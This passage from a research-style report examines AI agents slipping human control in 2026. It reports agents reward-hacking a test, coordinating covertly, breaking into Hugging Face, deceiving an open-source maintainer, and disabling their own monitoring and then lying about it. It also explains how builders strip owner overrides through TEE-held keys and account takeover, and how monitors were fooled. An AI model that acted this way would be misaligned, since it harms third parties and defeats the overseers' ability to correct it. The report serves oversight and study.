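No published test has had an agent run for months without help while earning enough to cover all its costs. The longest of the copying tests described here lasted seven days, and its worm ran on hijacked machines and earned nothing. Anthropic's shop stayed open for longer, but the agent running it depended on people and never had to copy itself. An agent might be good at both copying itself and earning money but still fail to combine them, for instance by spending its savings on new copies just before a bad month.

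Nobody has measured a realistic takedown rate either. Tests on a sealed network cannot measure it, because it depends on how quickly real hosting companies notice an unusual customer, how they respond to complaints, and whether they tell each other. To measure it, researchers would have to put an agent with money on the open internet and leave it there without warning the companies, which would be very close to releasing one.

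Even much shorter tests have caused trouble. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by October it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Tighter limits make the tests safer but less like the conditions that an agent outside human control would face.

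## Agents already built to run without an owner's override

Some developers have deliberately built agents that nobody can stop, or at least advertised them that way. Most come from the cryptocurrency world, where people call them decentralised agents. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) puts their total market value at $10 billion in December 2024. Unlike the agents in laboratory tests, these ran in public and handled real money. But in each of the best-known cases, a person or company could still have stopped the agent.

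### How builders remove the override

Self-custody prevents banks from controlling an agent's money, but the person who sets up the wallet usually sees its private key and could keep a copy. Builders prevent this by creating the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the machine's operator can't access it.

Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* explains how TEE_HEE, a bot that posted on X every 30 minutes, got sole control of its wallet and X account. The bot's program generated its wallet key inside the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and never sent it out. Taking over the X account was harder, because the developers had to supply the login details. The program checked that the linked email address had no recovery options, then changed the email and X passwords to new ones that only it had. It removed any phone number and connected apps from the X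 account and logged everyone else out. The processor then issued a signed certificate, called an attestation, containing the account's name and a fingerprint of the running software, which anyone could check against the published code.

Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, protect rules in a similar way. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep and check. Each computer runs the contract's code itself, so no single party can change or halt the contract unless its author wrote in that power. Xu gives the example of a contract that holds a customer's payment and releases it when an agent proves it has finished the job. Running a language model on every computer in a blockchain would take far too much computing power, so builders put the model, or the program that calls it, in a TEE and use smart contracts for money and rules.

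An agent can also rent its TEE from a decentralised network, where many hardware owners accept cryptocurrency from anyone. With this combination, no bank can freeze the funds, no founder can rewrite the contracts, and no host can copy the key.

TEE_HEE's builders admitted that they could still stop it by unplugging the single machine it ran on. They had also programmed it to reveal its passwords to them after seven days, and it relied on an outside service, OpenRouter, for its model's outputs. Whoever can approve updates to an agent can also override it by replacing it with a different one. A developer told Hu and colleagues that his company lets customers choose whether updates are controlled by one keyholder, several keyholders together, or a vote.

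### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal first posted on X on 17 June 2024, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* reports that he built it from Llama 70B, an open-weight model, using conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus.

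In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin (Arkham, 2024). That October, someone else launched GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by the bot's posts. Its total value peaked at more than $1 billion and later settled at around $80 million. Most of that belonged to other people, and IQ.wiki put the bot's own holdings at about $832,000 during the first surge, including 1.93 million GOAT tokens. Admirers later sent it hundreds of other tokens, which brought its portfolio to $43 million on paper, but CryptoRank noted that the bot couldn't sell them without essentially destroying the projects behind them.

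Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal "independently manages" its account and wallet. The claim about the wallet is wrong, since Ayrey has said publicly that he manages it himself. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey also sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin privately, on condition that the buyers held the tokens responsibly. Ayrey's plan to hand the bot's affairs to a non-profit foundation would transfer control to other people.

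Accounts differ on how freely the bot posted. Arkham said it tweeted autonomously, IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* described Ayrey as approving its posts, and Nous Research said a person had to copy and paste its outputs. The arrangement may have changed over time.

Truth Terminal therefore shows that an AI system can attract money without controlling any. This matters because a self-sovereign agent could run on gifts instead of income. At MiniMax's advertised price of $168 a week, Andreessen's $50,000 would keep a model running for more than five years.

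### Spore.fun

Spore.fun came closer to the definition. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which runs a decentralised cloud of TEEs, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a contest in which agents had to earn money, reproduce or die. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*.

Each agent issued its own memecoin, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could launch child agents with randomly altered copies of its settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut itself down.

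The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the three generations after them numbered six, four and one. The average number of children per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and 0. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead and only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

This lineage died out without a government or hosting company shutting it down. Part of the cause was "snipers", traders and bots that watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each child's coin the moment it launched, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money across seven possible launches, and later one that abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Although Spore.fun's rules left survival to the agents, people made the most important adaptations.

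The agents did change in other ways. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam rejected human involvement in designing its children and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories and to chance, not to any intent. An agent that its owner can't correct may still be easy for outsiders to steer through its memory. One of the developers recalled that people had spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token.

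Hu and Rong have given conflicting accounts of who could stop Spore.fun's agents. In *Sovereign Agents*, they describe Spore.fun as nearly maximally sovereign and write that even its developers cannot terminate an agent after launch. But in their earlier case study, from 2025, they wrote that the developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running an agent whose market value falls for two weeks. The case study is more credible because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system. *Sovereign Agents* may be right that developers can't read an agent's private key, but they don't need the key to stop the server.

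Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". But people could intervene through the patches and the kill switch, and those who owned a parent agent's coin could also vote on its children's characteristics, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

### Automaton

The most developed publicly documented project of 2026 is Automaton, a self-modifying agent program from Conway Research. Its creator, Sigil Wen, promoted it that February as the start of a new internet in which most users would be AI agents. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of these agents were already running, and that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they competed to earn money on prediction markets and by selling software services.

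Those figures come from an interview with the founder and are evidence of spending rather than income. At $1 an hour, $1,000 would run one copy of M2.5 for about six weeks. An agent that spends $1,000 in minutes needs either very high earnings or a sponsor willing to fund it.

Conway Research promises "No human operator required", but the same document includes an update from Wen about buying more servers for Conway Cloud. According to CryptoRank, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that Automaton was not self-sovereign because it relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He also argued more broadly, in remarks quoted by ForkLog, that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world and that it currently produces low-quality content instead of solving people's problems.

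Wen argues that building autonomous AI in the open is safer than building it in secret. Publishing the code lets researchers study it, but it also lets anyone run a version without Conway's servers. COAI Research's *Position* links the project to the risk of people gradually losing power to AI systems. For now, people can easily stop the agents by cutting off their money, because under the project's rules an agent that can't pay "stops existing".

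| Property | Truth Terminal | Spore.fun | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Partial: it wrote its own posts, but a person may have approved or posted them | Yes in daily operation, though developers patched the launch process | Built in, with little independent evidence of how well it works |
| Resource autonomy | Only advertised: it received gifts, and Ayrey controlled the wallet | Yes for some months in the original agent's case, from memecoins | It could spend, but earning enough was only advertised |
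| Persistence | No | Mostly advertised: agents reproduced, but on Phala's cloud and subject to a kill switch | Mostly advertised: it can copy itself, but onto Conway's servers |
| Adaptive capability | Not demonstrated | Limited: memory and settings changed, but people solved the hardest problems | It can edit its own code, but nobody has shown that this helps it survive |

### Why builders want agents they can't correct

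Hu and colleagues interviewed eight people with experience of deploying decentralised agents. Most were developers, founders or managers at blockchain companies, and one was an academic. They also analysed eight recordings from a 2025 Ethereum conference, whose speakers included Buterin.

Trust was the main motive. Investors in cryptocurrency projects often worry that a founder will sell all their coins and disappear. If only the agent holds the key, the founder can't do that. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also helps show customers that nobody has added a back door. Some interviewees also wanted to avoid concentrating power in one company.

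The same features prevent people from correcting the agent. If it misunderstands its task, or strangers plant false memories in it, the person who launched it may have no way to intervene. A kill switch would solve this, but customers would then have to trust whoever controlled it. Hu and colleagues call this a governance dilemma, in which builders remove the need to trust a person but leave everyone having to trust a language model that makes mistakes.

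The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because the power to stop an agent is separate from the power to take its money. A founder could hold a switch that freezes the agent without giving anyone access to the wallet. The founder could still abuse it, for example by betting that the agent's coin will fall and then switching the agent off, but requiring several unrelated people to approve a shutdown would make this harder. Another option is a shutdown condition that everyone can know in advance, such as Spore.fun's rule about falling market value. That rule wouldn't stop an agent that was making money by fraud, though.

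The study is better evidence of how builders justify these agents than of what their customers want. Hu and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts, and three of the eight worked for companies that provide decentralised computing, which gave those three a commercial reason to favour it.

### Sovereignty from infrastructure

In their 2026 paper, Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural sovereignty" for the independence an agent gets from where it runs rather than from a capable model. They divide the systems that support this independence into six layers: physical cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the network that rents out hardware, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the agent itself. Each layer's "hardness" is how well it resists interference by any one party. A system is harder if it runs on many machines, has large cash reserves,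 or uses code that nobody can change.

An agent can also be sovereign in only part of what it does. Freysa, another example, guarded a prize fund while people tried to talk it into paying out. Nobody could overrule its decisions about the money, but it had no comparable independence in anything else.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign with each added layer of infrastructure. A cable company carries encrypted traffic it can't read, and the computers that maintain a blockchain process every valid transaction. The owner of a rented machine can't see inside its trusted execution environment (TEE). Each party can reasonably argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

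A hardware owner who can't see what an agent is doing can still unplug it, if someone can work out which machine it is on, so Hu and Rong go too far when they conclude that traditional ways of holding people accountable don't apply. An agent is also only as hard to stop as the weakest layer it can't replace. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose neural network of 416 weights is calculated from its private key. The blockchain checks that link at every step and rejects any substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network, and its host had to resume it twice. Despite these checks, whoever runs the host could still halt or seize the agent.

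If courts hold developers liable only for agents they still control, developers may also have a reason to give up that control. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team expected to be legally responsible for an agent because they controlled whether it stayed running. Holding people liable for launching an agent that nobody can stop would remove this incentive, at least for developers whom investigators can identify.

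### What these agents still depend on

A key or kill switch that a person has kept is the easiest dependence to remove, because the builder only has to decide to give it up. Replacing a hosted model takes more work, but an agent can run an open-weight model instead, and some processors can now run models inside a TEE. This would answer Buterin's objection about OpenAI and Anthropic, though the agent would need to pay for the hardware.

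Social media accounts are harder to replace. Spore.fun's agents needed X to advertise their coins. X required a verified phone number for developer access, limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, and could suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. An agent could move to a decentralised network that can't ban it, but it would probably find far fewer buyers there.

Income is the biggest problem. Qu and colleagues observe that most such projects rely on a single source of money, usually memecoins. A memecoin is worth something only while people keep talking about it, and every new agent competes for the same attention. A fall in that market can bankrupt an agent and all its copies at once, however many machines they run on.

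## Incidents in 2026 in which agents left their bounds

Nobody designed the agents behind the main incidents of 2026 to run without an owner. Most of them were being tested or trained, and the people running them could switch them off. In the largest case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped the technical isolation of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. This case is also the best documented, because OpenAI and outside investigators each published a long report about it on 26 August.

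### From the first note to disclosure

The events began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for it. The note was in a shared service that agents used to install software. OpenAI had meant most agents to work alone, but others found the note and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board.

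| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
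| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data |
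| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told the public on 21 July |

Ball's account in Hyperdimensional, that no human knew what the agents were doing, is right about the attack but not about the weeks before it. OpenAI admits in its technical report that responders had already traced the June activity to agents using the service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. Better monitoring would have helped with the missed warnings, but the failure to act came from not passing on information and not giving someone the job of stopping the test.

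The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

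The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The agents also organised themselves. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted rules for claiming a job or vetoing a risky step. These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Even so, METR judged that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have. This gives some support to Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that agents become more effective in larger groups, although METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

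### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

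The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied. It checked the basic counts, for instance by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the findings about motive depend much more on the model's judgement.

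METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it acknowledges that better falsifications would have been harder to find.

OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions.

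METR's review ended on 13 July, so it did not cover the six days in which agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. This gap matters most for judging loss of control, because an agent trying to hide on its developer's computers would need that kind of access. The public has only OpenAI's account of those six days.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI calls their behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag, without attacking Hugging Face.

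The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for there. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for solutions, while METR stresses that they were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had its analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. Most agents had both motives, so the disagreement is fairly small, though nobody checked these classifications in detail.

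In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be right, since the agents had no evident wish to do damage.

Impossible tasks made the cheating worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

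Agents also took on goals from each other. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI described one agent that hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. METR quoted a third agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

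Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been social engineering (manipulating people to get access). These objections rarely changed what the group did. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

OpenAI traces much of this to training. It had taught its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes they generalised this to channels it had not approved. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and some were rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also increased.

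The behaviour also depended on the set-up. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' agents, but less so about the research models inside AI companies, which often run without those protections.

### What the agents did not do

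Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any agent copied its weights, bought compute or tried to survive being shut down. The agents took over a sandbox that another company's customer was renting and used it to reach the internet and launch attacks, but there is no sign that they ran a model there. OpenAI supplied all the compute that the models ran on.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but doesn't know what. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

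METR found agents that agreed, for the sake of the group, to experiments likely to ruin their own task, and in a number of cases the experiment ended the agent's run. This is nearly the opposite of self-preservation, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because these agents tried to make their work outlast them. The agent that started the July message board, for example, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget.

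On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July they had shut down what they believed was all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version running. OpenAI describes it as low-traffic and does not say that an agent was hiding it. The discovery suggests that even a company with full control of its computers can take days to find everything it wants to switch off.

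### Other cases in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

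AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and have found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also misconfigured some tasks so that they looked impossible, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when the intended solution was available. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

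Anthropic then found three incidents of its own when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model needed a phone number to open an account. It tried to get money to buy a number, failed, and found a free way to register.

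More cases from before July came to light later. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, in May. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

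In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases caused much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they bear more directly on control, because monitoring is how a company would notice a rogue deployment.

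An Alibaba-affiliated team reported that an agent called ROME diverted computing power during training to try to mine cryptocurrency. The report is disputed, but if it is accurate, this is the only one of these cases in which an agent used computing power in a way that could have earned money. Even so, the machines belonged to the people training ROME, who could take them back.

### How the cases score

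The table uses Qu and colleagues' four properties and the three degrees of loss of control from Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research.

| Case | Operational independence | Resource autonomy | Persistence | Adaptive capability | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, for days | No: OpenAI supplied the compute | Partial: notes and access outlasted single runs, but no agent moved its model elsewhere | Yes: agents rebuilt the message board and changed tactics when blocked | Deviation, the most serious here |
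| AISI's test | Yes | No | Slight: one agent left accounts that later agents used | Yes: one changed its story when challenged | Deviation |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes | No: one agent tried to get money and failed | None reported | Some: it found a free alternative | Deviation |
| Medicare portal | Apparently | None reported | None reported | Unknown | Deviation, if the effects were minor |
| OpenAI's October cases | Yes | None reported | None reported, though weaker monitoring could help an agent persist | Unclear | Deviation |
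| ROME (disputed) | Yes, during training | Attempted at most | None reported | Unclear | Deviation |

None of the agents was close to self-sovereign, mainly because none could pay for itself. None of the cases meets the 2026 Safety Report's definition of loss of control either, since people regained control within days at a bearable cost. Nobody has published a figure for the damage to Hugging Face, but nothing suggests that it approached the $1.4 billion threshold for Apollo's second degree of loss of control.

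METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that it began before July, scores each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and on what it did to avoid detection. These scores distinguish incidents better than the term "deviation", which covers both the attack on Hugging Face and a shopping agent that buys something without asking. The attack on Hugging Face would rank very high on the first scale. AISI's case was arguably worse on the second, because its agent deceived people, whereas OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

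### Disagreements about what the incidents mean

On 6 August IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents Level 2 on the scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had designed for it. It chose that level because agents had moved from test environments into real systems, and because several incidents showed the same indicator, the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the three incidents had different causes and that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. OpenAI's isolation failed, for example, whereas AISI had deliberately left internet access on. None of the three happened in ordinary commercial use. The firm's point is good advice for a company deciding what to fix, but it is a weaker argument against a general warning level, because agents that overreach under several different set-ups are more worrying than agents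 that do so under only one.

Level 2 may be too low by IST's own rules. The scale puts a situation at Level 3 when two or more indicators appear together, and IST found three in AISI's case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 4 might require measurable harm as well, which AISI did not find. IST also made its assessment before anyone had published the full reports on Hugging Face or disclosed the Medicare breach.

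Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the METR investigation, was much more alarmed. She said that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they went to deceive. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and thought frontier agents would probably be able to sustain one within about six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and eventually control its research. Governments that depended on those models would be exposed too.

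The events of 19 July give this some support, since agents running on one model picked up access that agents running on another had left behind. But the 50% figure has no clear meaning, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The later steps also differ in kind from the earlier ones, because they require agents to hide from people for months and keep a shared goal across several generations of models. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade humans, and the agents' shared goal was to pass a test that would soon be over. Cotra accepts that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but says they easily could have been sneaky if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. Her prediction about hidden deployments is more useful than the percentage, because investigators can look for a hidden deployment.

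In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue", the usual word for such agents, an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides important issues. He has a point, since the word suggests rebellion, and these agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. It can also draw attention away from the staff who decided not to stop the test in June. If "rogue" means only acting against what a developer or operator authorised, it fits OpenAI's agents well, because their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw. It fits AISI's agents less well, because AISI had never told them not to manipulate people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

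## How loss of control is detected, reported and stopped

OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any point in July, but the alert that led its staff to the agents came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. To stop an agent, somebody has to notice what it is doing and tell someone who can stop it. Researchers and governments have begun work on detecting, reporting and stopping agents, mostly with AI developers in mind rather than agents without an owner.

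### Counting incidents from posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for signs that AI systems have misbehaved in ordinary use. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) calls the method open-source intelligence, meaning it uses only public information.

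The Observatory collects posts that mention AI alongside words for deception or alarm and include a picture or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discards clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9 on how well they show an AI system acting against its user's intentions, hiding what it was doing, or both. The Observatory keeps posts that score at least 5, excludes experiments and merges posts about the same event.

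Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this process reduced 3.39 million posts to 183,420, then to 895, and finally to 698 separate incidents. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, which means the evidence was clear but partial, the behaviour was minor, or the post was not fully credible. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

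None of the 698 incidents was a catastrophe, and most of the damage was easy to repair. But a few bear on the ordinary means of control. After an operator revoked one agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. Another agent, JARVIS, had too much work, so it started a second agent on rented servers without asking its user. A third, which controlled a cryptocurrency treasury, sent a stranger about $270,000 in tokens after he had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

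The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the cheap model's screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. So the rise in incidents doesn't come only from people talking more about misbehaving AI. It could still come from people using more agents, since several new ones came out that winter. The Observatory can't tell, because it doesn't know how many interactions went well.

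The total is less reliable than the trend. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested Opus on 52 posts and found that it agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But real incidents are rare among the posts it judges, and only about 0.5% of those posts passed. If Opus wrongly passed just one in 400 of the others, about 450 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts could not reveal such a rare error. But a constant error rate would not produce a 4.9-fold rise.

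The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the exact figure as 306. That is about ten a day, the same rate as in the month to 12 March, so the rate had evidently fallen by about half by June before rising again. July may still have been a record for a calendar month. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their incident public in July, which may have prompted people to post about their own agents.

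### What the counts miss

The count includes an incident only if a user notices it, thinks it matters and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. Confidentiality rules prevent many other developers from sharing what happened at work, and people who use AI in hospitals or government offices may not post on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think the true number is almost certainly higher.

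AI companies see far more than the public does. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Reset to Zero*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. That figure isn't comparable with public counts, because a company's software may flag many harmless events that users wouldn't bother to post. But the gap shows how little a public count can reveal about behaviour inside a company.

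Databases that draw on news stories pick up even fewer cases of this kind. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all types from May to July, about half as many as the Observatory found in July alone. An automated entry in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the Observatory's whole July count as a single incident.

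A self-sovereign agent would be especially hard to find this way because it has no user who would notice it ignoring an instruction. Its customers would see only a finished translation or blog post, with nothing unusual to report. The Observatory is good at finding agents whose owners are paying attention, which are also the easiest to stop.

### Looking inside four AI companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

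For the first part, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. To assess motive, METR relied mainly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

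A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent would, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had been reading them. Because current models write out their reasoning on hard problems, METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do the same without being caught. This protection works only where a company monitors the reasoning, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped in July.

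METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The July incident fits this conclusion well, but it also shows how much the conclusion depends on an "active investigation" taking place. For weeks, nobody with the authority to stop OpenAI's agents was looking. Once the company made the search a priority, it shut down most of the activity within days.

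METR's findings come from February and March and don't cover agents outside the companies. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies tightened containment after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind.

### What developers have to report

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, also covers incident reporting.

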